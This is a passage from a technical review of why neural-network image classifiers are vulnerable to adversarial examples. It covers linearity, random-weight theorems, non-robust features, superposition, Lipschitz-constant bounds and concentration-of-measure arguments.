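Sotoudeh and Thakur directly tested the assumption behind this account in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its scores along any straight line between two images form connected straight segments. Their algorithm finds every point where two segments meet. It follows the line through the first layer and splits it wherever a unit's input crosses zero, since the unit switches on or off there. It then follows each segment through the next layer and repeats the splitting.

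They applied it to lines from a test image to a copy that the gradient sign method had altered and the network classified differently. They found many joints on these lines, which would have none if the network were linear over that distance. They also counted the joints along lines of the same length in random directions. For ordinarily trained networks on one of their two datasets, the adversarial line had a median of 1.36 times as many joints as the random one, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. These networks therefore usually have more joints along adversarial directions than along random ones.

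Many joints would not matter if the gradient hardly changed at each one, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on every segment, weighting each segment by its length. The average error was above 250%. They concluded that the linear approximation is poor in these regions and that the linear account rests on a false assumption.

Their result refutes the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial copy share one flat piece or lie on pieces with nearly the same slope. Many small aligned changes could still add up to a large change in the score, because the 250% figure doesn't show how much the slope changes along the line from the image to its copy. A gradient is a list of d numbers, and most of them can change without affecting the slope along one particular line. Suppose the gradient has length 1 at the image and differs from that by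 a vector of length 2.5 further along the line. If that vector is at right angles to the line, the score still changes exactly as the original slope predicted, but if it points backwards, the score may move the wrong way.

It is also compatible with the nearly flat decision boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues measured, because a network's scores can be nonlinear even where its boundary is flat. A staircase, for example, has straight, parallel edges even though its height changes in jumps.

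The claim that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear" is weaker. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer joints for the same change in the input, so the more robust networks were also more linear. A linear function is safe if its slope is small compared with its score, so the vulnerability comes from the slope rather than from linearity.

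Adversarial training also shows that a single gradient step can miss adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on examples made with the gradient sign method, and its error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) point out in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that models trained this way remained vulnerable to attacks that take several steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

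The linear account holds up only as an explanation of why a small, well-aimed perturbation can change the output much more than noise of the same size. It doesn't explain why training should produce weights that give a small score and a large combined slope.

### Networks that have learned nothing

One possibility is that training does not create the weakness at all. A random linear function already has it. If the weights point in a random direction, only about 1/√d of the input's length typically lies along them, so the distance from an input x to the point where the score changes sign is about

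‖x‖ / √d.

For the photograph with 150,528 values, this is about 0.25% of the image's length. Several groups have proved that the outputs of ReLU networks with random weights are almost as easy to flip.

In the earlier paper *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) counted how many pixels an attacker has to change. Near any input, a ReLU network with m classes acts as a linear map from d pixel values to m scores, so adjusting about m pixels is enough to move the scores in any chosen direction. The attacker can repeat this with the same pixels until the label changes. On MNIST, which has ten classes, changing one set of 11 pixels was enough to make the network label a digit as any other digit. But the argument puts no limit on how much each pixel changes, and the new values may lie outside the range from black to white.

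Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, built on this work but measured the change to the input by its Euclidean length. They studied networks with random weights and fixed depth, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for any fixed non-zero input x of dimension d, following the gradient over a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with probability approaching 1 as d grows.

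The proof compares the size of the score with the size of its gradient. For an input of length √d, the score's absolute value is very likely to be at most about √(log d). The gradient's length stays above a fixed positive constant throughout a ball around the input, because a random matrix that reduces the dimension can still reach every output direction when many units are switched off. Moving the input a distance of order √(log d) against the gradient therefore makes a positive score negative, and moving it along the gradient makes a negative score positive.

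Bubeck and colleagues extended the result to two-layer networks wider than the input and showed that one gradient step is enough to change the sign of the score. With the input again scaled to length √d, the score and the length of the gradient are both of order 1. When the units are smooth, the gradient changes by only about 1/√d for each unit of distance, so it stays nearly constant over a step of length about 1. A step of that length is therefore enough to move the score across zero.

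With smooth units, their theorem allows widths up to nearly exponential in d. With ReLU units, the width must be at least of order d · (log d)² and well below exp(d^0.24). They also simulated random networks and searched along the gradient for a change of sign. With one hidden layer, and with dimension and width both above 50, the output changed sign for all 10,000 samples. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, at somewhat larger sizes. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other kinds of units in the two-layer case and proves that the required perturbation, relative to the input's length, shrinks to zero as the dimension and width grow.

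Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement that layers shrink. For any fixed depth, they proved that a step along the gradient flips the sign with probability at least 1 − δ, and that its length satisfies

‖step‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ c · √(log(1/δ) / d).

Here δ is the chance of failure, and the constant c grows exponentially with the number of layers. The narrowest layer must be at least as wide as a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. In the proof, that power is 240 for each hidden layer, which requires a network far larger than any real one, so the evidence for practical sizes comes from the simulations.

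Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that when the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, so its output almost never changes sign.

These theorems hold for any distribution of inputs, including ones that some other classifier could handle robustly, so the vulnerability they describe comes from the network rather than the data. But a random network hasn't learned any correct answers that a perturbation could change, and its scores are small because it hasn't been trained. Training pushes the scores for the training images away from zero, which could move those images away from the decision boundary.

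In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, after scaling each MNIST image to length 28 so that ‖x‖/√d = 1. For most of 1,000 images, they found an adversarial example within a few units. The distance after training was therefore still of the same order of magnitude that the theory gives for random weights. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear for the same reason, and the joints that Sotoudeh and Thakur counted suggest that they don't do so fully. Other proofs deal with the solutions that gradient training converges to.

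### Patterns that predict the label but look like noise

In the linear and random-weight accounts, an adversarial perturbation need not contain any real evidence about the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it often does, in a form people cannot see.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each image. Suppose a faint texture has an average value of 0.1 on cats (y = +1) and −0.1 on dogs (y = −1), and a small perturbation can shift it by 0.5. The texture is useful because the average of y · f(x)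 is 0.1, but it is not robustly useful because an attack can lower that average to −0.4. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using such a texture.

To test this, they built a training set in which the labels looked wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
3. Change the image slightly until the network answers "cat", and store it with the label "cat".
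4. Train a new network on these images only, then test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the pictures in the new training set look wrongly labelled. If the perturbations were only quirks of the first network, the new network should learn nothing useful about real cats. In one version of the experiment, a fixed rule determined the new label from the true class. With perturbations of l2 size 0.5, the new network had 43.7% accuracy on the original test set, compared with 10% for guessing. Nakkiran quotes the 43.7% figure from their results. A network that relied on visible shapes would do worse than guessing, because dog shapes, for example, always had the wrong label in this training set.

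In another version, they chose each new label at random. The shapes then carried no information about the label, so even a faint visible cue in the perturbation could help the new network. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such robust cues account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. The fixed-rule version is therefore more convincing, because a weak visible cue would have to outweigh the much stronger shape that contradicts it.

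In a converse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, adjusted an unrelated starting image until the network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values for both. The adjusted images kept the features that the robust network used, while other features no longer had any connection to the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy both on clean test images and under attack. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, the newly trained network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. The same training procedure thus produced a robust or a fragile network depending on the data.

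### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran replied that other adversarial examples provide no such evidence. He trained one target network and ten more of the same design from different random starts. He then searched for perturbations that made the target network choose the wrong class while the other ten still chose the right one. He tested the perturbed examples on a newly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment, with each label moved to the next class. He limited the perturbations to a radius of 8/255 in l-infinity and 2.5 in l2.

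| Attack | Success on the target network | Success on a new network | Relabelling: accuracy on true labels | Relabelling: accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled other networks. A network trained on the perturbed images learned to match the visible shapes to their shifted labels and learned nothing useful about the true labels. So the same network has both kinds of adversarial examples at the same radius, and the attack determines which kind a researcher finds.

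Nakkiran also gave a case where the data contain no fragile pattern. In his task with black and white images, he gave 10% of the images the wrong label and trained a network on 10,000 examples until it fitted 99.9% of them. A change of 0.01 per pixel value then flipped the network's label for almost every test image, although a classifier that adds up the pixels would withstand a change of 0.9. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data. Nakkiran attributes the loss of robustness to the steep function needed to fit the wrong labels.

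The distances in his task suggest that the wrong labels did not make this outcome inevitable. Each image has 3,072 values, and the pixel noise alone puts two images of the same shade about 4.5 apart in l2. A function could fit a mislabelled image with a bump of radius 2.2 without affecting the other images. A change of 0.01 per value has an l2 length of only 0.55, too short to move a typical test image into one of those bumps. So there is a function that fits all the noise and withstands the attack, but training did not produce it.

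Ilyas and colleagues accepted the counterexamples but said they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features. They added that a new network does not learn from perturbations that don't transfer, as they would expect if transfer depends on shared features. Nakkiran's objection to their definition is harder to answer. He argues that for any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that agrees with it on all the data, so the definition does not pick out a property of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had conceded that their definitions admit some such artificial features, and they rely on their experiments instead.

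Later work still distinguishes between the two kinds of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment and uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

### More features than dimensions

A more recent explanation is based on how a network stores its features. A layer with n units can represent only n features if each needs a direction at right angles to all the others. In superposition, the layer represents many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which works if few features are active at once. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is the norm. The image network ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than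 128,000 vocabulary items from 4,096.

When features overlap, activating one slightly raises or lowers the readings of others, which is called interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how a network can use negative biases to cancel these small false readings. This works as long as the total interference stays small. An attacker can increase the interference beyond what the biases can cancel by activating features that never occur together in natural images, and the false readings in one layer then become inputs to the next.

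In a rough calculation, 1,000 features point in random directions in a 512-dimensional space, so two of them typically overlap by 1/√512 ≈ 0.044. If ten features are fully active on a natural image, their interference with another feature, the target, is about √10 × 0.044 ≈ 0.14, and a bias of −0.3 removes it. An attacker then adds 0.05 to each of the roughly 500 features that overlap positively with the target. Their average overlap is about 0.035, so the target's reading rises by 500 × 0.05 × 0.035 ≈ 0.9, three times the size of the bias. Adding 0.05 to 500 features chosen at random would typically move the reading by only 0.05. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, but applied to features instead of pixels.

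In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that interference between features makes attacks possible in toy models, small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. If such a network has room for every feature, changing one input feature affects only the matching output. When features share dimensions, which is called superposition, small changes to many inputs can add up in a single output. So superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable in this way. But the toy models' inputs are already separate features, whereas an image network has to extract its features from pixels, and that step may be fragile too.

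Adversarial examples can occur without superposition. The linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s computed a single score and had no hidden layer in which features could overlap, yet the gradient sign attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

### Observations that would separate these explanations

The transfer of adversarial perturbations between networks is evidence that random weights are not the whole explanation. The gradients of two independent random networks are almost at right angles, so a perturbation made for one moves the other's score only about 1/√d as far. But when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged perturbations made for a network trained on one half of MNIST, they often fooled networks trained on the other half. Something the networks learned from the data must have made them vulnerable in similar directions. The perturbations that Nakkiran built to avoid transfer are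 more likely to exploit a weakness specific to one set of weights.

The linear account and that of Ilyas and colleagues are largely compatible, and transfer between models is not evidence for one over the other. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels is a non-robust feature, and a weighted sum is a natural way to detect it. The linear account explains how small changes to such a pattern can change the score so much, while the relabelling experiment gives a reason why training would put weight on the pattern.

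To tell whether non-robust features or superposition is the cause, researchers would have to vary how crowded a network's features are while keeping the data and the clean accuracy fixed. A network with a separate dimension for every feature should still be easy to fool if the cause is fragile patterns in the data, because it still uses those patterns, but it should be much more robust if the cause is interference. The training set that Ilyas and colleagues built from a robust network's features can't be used to distinguish the two explanations, because removing the fragile patterns probably also left the new network with fewer features to store, and so with less overlap.

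Tracing an attack through the hidden layers would be a more direct test. When a network classifies a perturbed image of a dog as a cat, the cat score may have risen because features that normally indicate cats became active, as Ilyas and colleagues' account implies. It may instead have risen because many features unrelated to cats became slightly active, which would suggest interference.

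## Measurements of how steep trained networks are

A successful attack proves that a network's slope reaches a certain value near one image. The maximum slope over all inputs is the network's Lipschitz constant. Researchers estimate it from above using the weights, or from below using slopes at particular inputs. For large networks, the two estimates can differ greatly.

### Upper bounds from the weights

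Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant. The method treats the network as a chain of layers, each of which typically multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds constants and applies the ReLU. The matrix can lengthen a vector by at most a factor equal to the matrix's largest singular value, called its spectral norm. Adding constants leaves distances unchanged, and the ReLU never increases them. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most this norm, and the network's is at most the product of the norms for all its layers.

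Szegedy and colleagues found that AlexNet's five convolutional layers stretch a difference between two inputs by factors of at most 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and its three fully connected layers by at most 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of these factors is 792,792, which leaves out the contrast-normalisation layers because the paper gives only a formula for them.

For an image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a score margin of 10, this bound guarantees a safe l2 radius of 10 / (√2 × 792,792), or about 0.000009. The changes that made AlexNet classify images as "ostrich" had an average l2 length of about 2.5, assuming each image has 150,528 values. With the same score margin, an attack of that length shows only that the slope reaches at least 2.8 somewhere near the image. The maximum slope there could be anywhere between 2.8 and 792,792.

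Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist, although a bound that is small compared with the score margin rules them out. A network with a large bound can still be safe at a given image because the bound is loose or because the steepest region is far from any real image.

### Why the product is too large

The product of the norms equals the true Lipschitz constant only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal differences and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every difference at its original length, or shorten it where a ReLU outputs zero.

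Scaman and Virmaux calculated how much the product of the layers' maximum stretches overestimates a network's steepness in an idealised case, where each layer stretches one direction far more than all others and these directions are random. Even if the ReLUs that are on are chosen to maximise alignment, only about 1/π of the stretched length lines up with the next layer's main direction. A five-layer network has four sets of ReLUs between its layers, so the product is too large by a factor of about π⁴ ≈ 97.

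Their own method, SeqLip, accounts for some of the misalignment. It works on neighbouring pairs of layers, dividing each middle layer's stretching between the two pairs it belongs to. For each pair, it looks for the on-off pattern of ReLUs that gives the most stretching, then multiplies the results. They tested it on small networks with two inputs, for which a fine grid search comes close to the true constant.

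| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product was about five times the grid value with four layers and over 1,100 times with ten. SeqLip was still 144 times the grid value with ten layers. Adding layers made these networks somewhat steeper, but it increased the upper bounds much more.

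For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product of 36.2 million and an approximate SeqLip bound of 5.45 million. Their product is far above 792,792 partly because they used different weights. They left open whether such values are close to the true Lipschitz constant.

### Why nobody computes the exact value

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network requires finding the steepest of its linear pieces. Each piece corresponds to a pattern of units that are on or off. A layer with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, conceivable patterns, which is too many to check one at a time.

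Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. No efficient method can therefore work for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof shows that such a method could also maximise a convex quadratic function over a high-dimensional cube, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that, under standard assumptions, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tight estimate. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) cites a later result that approximation within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. It also proves, under a common assumption about computation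 time, that the time needed for exact computation with one hidden layer grows like the network's size raised to a power that increases with the number of inputs. A grid search that works for two inputs is therefore impractical for photographs.

These are worst-case theorems, and a particular trained network may be easier. Several methods give tighter upper bounds than the product of norms, including LipSDP (Fazlyab and colleagues, 2019), which uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, list LipSDP among the tighter estimates but chose not to use such methods, because the computation required would have limited their study to small datasets such as MNIST or at most CIFAR-10.

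### Lower bounds from slopes at data points

The slope at any one input can't exceed the Lipschitz constant, so the steepest slope over a set of inputs is a lower bound on that constant. At each training input, Khromov and Singh compute the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every score with respect to every input value. Its norm is the steepest slope at that input, meaning the largest ratio of the change in the scores to a very small change in the input. Their lower bound is the largest norm over the training set.

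The simpler alternative is to divide the difference in scores between two training examples by the distance between them. This misses steep stretches between the two examples. On one small trained network, the pair with the largest ratio gave 8.8, while the Jacobians gave 19.4.

Computing Jacobians for large networks takes a lot of computation. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, and for ResNet-50 each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Computing them all for one saved copy of the network takes almost as much computation as training it, so Khromov and Singh used 200,000 images. In a check on the smaller ResNet-18, random samples of that size gave an average maximum of 249, about 10.5% below the value for the full training set.

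For ResNet-50, the upper and lower bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. Even before training, the upper bound was around 10²⁷, which is so large that it gives almost no information about the network.

Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer to the steepness that matters, which is the steepest slope on or near the data. They tested a network with two inputs and 45 training points in three overlapping classes. The training points gave a lower bound of 135.8, and the product of norms gave an upper bound of 389.1. A dense search at a million points found a steepest slope of 144.2, 6% above the lower bound. The network was steepest near its decision boundaries, and the training points lay close to them.

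When the 1,000 images at which ResNet-18 had the steepest slopes were averaged in pairs, the slopes at the blends were larger than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. On CIFAR-10, perturbing each training image with a PGD attack of l2 radius 0.5 changed the maximum slope by no more than 6% in either direction.

Only the two-input test is close to exhaustive. Blended images cover almost none of a space with 150,528 dimensions, and PGD searches for a high loss rather than a steep slope. Both methods could miss a narrow steep region. The lower bound is good evidence about typical slopes near real images, but it can't replace the upper bound in a certificate.

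### Slopes grow during training

A network with small random starting weights is nearly flat. Khromov and Singh tracked one with a single hidden layer of 256 units as it trained on MNIST1D, a dataset of 4,000 short signals with 40 values each. In one run, the lower bound on its steepness was 0.37 at the start, 1.3 after 1,000 passes through the data, 9.9 after 10,000 and 19.4 after 50,000. Late in training, the bound grew roughly as the square root of the number of passes.

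They compared this width with an extremely wide layer of 65,536 units, averaging four runs for each. In the narrower network, the lower bound grew by a factor of 63 and the upper bound by a factor of 66. In the wider one, the factors were 40 and 10. Even the wide network ended up far steeper than it began, although some theories treat a very wide network as hardly changing from its random start. The lower bound for ResNet-50 on ImageNet also grew, again at about a square-root rate late in training.

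Some growth in steepness is unavoidable, because a nearly constant function can't separate ten classes. Cross-entropy also contributes, since a network that already classifies every example correctly can still lower its loss by enlarging its scores. It can't be the only cause, because Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with squared error, which penalises scores that overshoot their targets.

How long the slopes keep growing depends on the size of the network. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 after changing 20% of the training labels at random. They measured the root-mean-square of the slopes at the training images, which is less sensitive to a single very large slope than the maximum is. Small networks could not fit all the labels, and their slopes soon levelled off. Networks just large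 enough to fit them needed long training, and their slopes kept rising throughout. Much larger networks fitted the labels quickly, and their slopes then rose slowly.

### Slopes rise and then fall with width

The same pattern appears across finished networks of different widths. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and varied the number of channels in each layer. The table gives the steepest slope for one run at each width, both on the training images and on the same images after the PGD attack.

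| Channels in first layer | Parameters | Parameters per training image | Steepest slope, training images | Steepest slope, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 0.2 | 148 | 140 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 0.4 | 634 | 658 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 0.8 | 756 | 739 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 3.1 | 172 | 173 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 6.9 | 124 | 129 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 12.2 | 106 | 102 |

As network size increases, the slope rises about fivefold and then falls by a factor of seven. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit its training data. Error on new data often falls, peaks near the same size and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. A common explanation is that a network at the threshold has very few ways to fit the data, most of them steep, while a larger one has many, and training tends to find a smoother one.

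Gamba and colleagues found the same rise and fall in convolutional networks and ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They trained the convolutional networks and ResNets without weight decay or other explicit regularisation, so the fall in those networks came from size and ordinary training. The fall also appeared when they measured slopes on test images and on random noise.

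The product of norms does not always follow this pattern. It peaked near the threshold in the networks for which Gamba and colleagues report it, but Khromov and Singh saw it start to rise again at large widths in fully connected networks on MNIST1D. Because the product can be wrong by many orders of magnitude, its trend is weaker evidence than the trend in the measured slopes.

Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that noisier data shifted the peak to wider networks. At a fixed width, the slope first rose with the share of shuffled labels, as the network fitted them, and then fell once there was too much noise to fit. A network that can't fit random labels does best by predicting nearly the same thing everywhere, which makes its function very smooth. The widest networks fitted random labels with gentler slopes than networks with fewer parameters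 did.

These measurements agree in direction with Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness. The smallest network in the table has a lower slope than the 20-channel network, but this does not contradict the law, which applies only to models that fit the training data below the noise level. From 20 to 40 channels, the number of parameters quadruples, so the law's lower bound on the slope, of order √(nd/p), halves. The measured slope falls by a factor of 1.6. The two factors need not match, because a lower bound does not predict a trained network's actual slope, and these networks were trained with cross-entropy, which does not fix the scale of their scores.

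Adding parameters can also make a network steeper. Khromov and Singh trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units each on MNIST1D. From two hidden layers upwards, the lower bound on steepness grew roughly as the square of the depth, although all of these networks had more parameters than training examples. The fall they measured came from making networks wider, so it doesn't show that adding parameters in other ways would also reduce steepness.

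### The scale of the scores is arbitrary

In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) conclude that a classifier's Lipschitz constant need not reflect the shape of its decision boundary, because rescaling the classifier's scores changes the constant but none of its answers. A less steep network can even have a smaller guaranteed safe radius. With two classes and one score, a network with a constant of 100 and a score of 20 at some image is safe within a radius of 0.2, while one with a constant of 50 and a score of 5 is guaranteed to be safe only within a radius of 0.1.

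The arbitrary scale affects comparisons between training methods. Khromov and Singh found slightly lower constants when training with squared error than with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy network's constant became much smaller when they applied the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the network's answers did not change.

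It also leaves the results on training time ambiguous. If a network's slopes and score margins both grow 63-fold, its certified radii stay the same. Determining whether training makes a network easier to fool therefore requires the score margins as well as the slopes. The width results are ambiguous for the same reason, although larger scores alone would not obviously produce a peak at the interpolation threshold.

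In regression, the labels fix the scale of the outputs. A model that has to output +1 and −1 can't multiply its outputs by ten without ruining the fit. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem avoids the problem of arbitrary scale because it is about squared error, but the problem returns if the theorem is applied to a classifier trained with cross-entropy.

### Self-attention has no global constant

Most current language models and many vision models are transformers, whose self-attention layers replace the value of each part of the input, such as a patch of an image, with a weighted average over all the parts. The weights depend on products of the parts' values, so the response to a small change grows with the size of those values. Khromov and Singh report that *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant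 when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

A simplified layer with three parts shows why. Let each part be a single number, with values 0, t and −t, and let the weights for a part be proportional to the exponentials of its products with all three parts. For the first part these products are all 0, so the weights are equal and its new value is 0. Now raise the first part to a small number δ. The weight on t increases, the weight on −t decreases, and the new value becomes approximately

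(2t² + 1) · δ / 3.

The slope is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and no single constant bounds it for every t.

Pixel values have limits, so the slope over actual images can still be finite. But the product of norms requires a constant for each layer that holds for every possible input to that layer, and standard attention doesn't have one. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh could therefore report only the slopes measured at 50,000 images. Designers can modify the attention layers so that a finite constant exists, which is one of several ways to constrain networks to be smooth.

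### Measuring the margin instead

The margin in image space does not depend on the scale of the scores, and it is defined even for a classifier with no finite Lipschitz constant. Von Berg and colleagues measure its average over the data, which they call class stability, and a related quantity based on score margins. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both measures increased with network width and broadly followed the trend in test accuracy. Traditional measures based on the size of the weights were largely uninformative.

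Attacks give only upper limits on margins, so a network on which the attack works badly will look more stable than it is. Slopes measured at data points also make a network look smoother than it is, because they miss the steepest places.

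## Whether the data allow a smooth and accurate classifier

A network's steepness near real images is a defect only if a smoother function could classify the same images as accurately. Measurements published in 2020 suggested that such functions exist for standard image datasets, although several proofs from 2018 appear to rule them out for high-dimensional data.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task with a simple rule in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which.

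They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then attacked it with PGD, keeping each point on its own sphere so that the correct label could not change. The attack found errors at an average l2 distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

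A smooth and perfect classifier exists, so the data do not make this outcome inevitable. The score ‖x‖ − 1.15 is negative on the inner sphere and positive on the outer one. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and moving a point on either sphere by less than 0.15 does not change the score's sign.

### The half-space calculation

Gilmer and colleagues proved that a classifier with even a small error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most of its points. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For μ = 1%, z is 2.33. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

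z / √d.

To see why, suppose the classifier is wrong wherever the first coordinate is greater than some value a. In high dimensions, the first coordinate of a random point is almost exactly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so it exceeds a with probability μ when a = z/√d. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero and must move a distance of about a to reach the errors. Staying on the sphere makes the path only slightly longer, because a is small.

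For an error set of a given size, the average distance from points on the sphere to the set is largest when the set is a cap, the part of the sphere that a half-space cuts off. This follows from an isoperimetric theorem that Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman published in 1977. The proof in the appendix of Gilmer and colleagues' paper has an extra factor of √2, but the curve they plot omits it and matches the distances they measured from simulated caps.

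| Share of the sphere misclassified | Largest average distance, d = 500 | Largest average distance, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 0.01% | 0.17 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 | 0.013 |

Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. For a classifier with 99% accuracy in as many dimensions as a standard photograph has, the nearest error to a typical input would be at most about 0.6% of the input's length away. Lowering the error rate increases this distance only slowly. Doubling the distances in the first row would require an error rate below 2 in a million.

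Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes and compared them with this limit. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance from a typical point to an error was close to the largest possible for that rate. This held even for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. On this task, therefore, only a lower error rate could have made the networks much more robust.

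### From spheres to other distributions

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any distribution with concentration of measure. In such a distribution, if a set contains at least half of the inputs, all but a small share of the inputs, at most α(b), lie within a distance b of that set. They proved that if a classifier's error rate is above α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

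Suppose at least half of the inputs were further than b from every error. Widening this half by b would take in all but a share α(b) of the inputs. The error rate is larger than α(b), so the widened set would include an error, and some input in the original half would be within b of it, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of the inputs are therefore within b of an error, and widening this set of inputs again brings in almost all the rest.

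Their result covers images whose pixels vary independently, with distance measured by the number of pixels changed. For 784 independent pixels and an error rate of 1%, the bound they use implies that changing 65 pixels is enough to cause an error on more than half of all images. But neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images are concentrated.

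Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced the assumption about the error rate with one about how widely each class is spread. Their images fill a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, which is 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, the probability that a random image from it is either misclassified or within l2 distance r of a different answer is at least

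1 − U · exp(−2πr²) / (2πr).

With U = 1 and r = 1, this is 99.97% in any number of dimensions, although opposite corners of a 150,528-dimensional cube are 388 apart.

Real classes are much less evenly spread than this. Suppose each of 1,000 pixel values stays in the same half of the brightness range across all images in a class. The class then fits in 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the cube's volume, so U is at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. At r = 10, the bound gives no information once U exceeds about 10²⁷⁵. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the bound is even weaker for l-infinity perturbations.

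Their theorem also counts every change of answer as adversarial, even when the new answer is correct. If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, most images of one class lie close to genuine images of the other, and a perfect classifier should change its answer between them. Petersen and Zech's definition requires the correct label to stay the same, so these images would not be adversarial examples under it.

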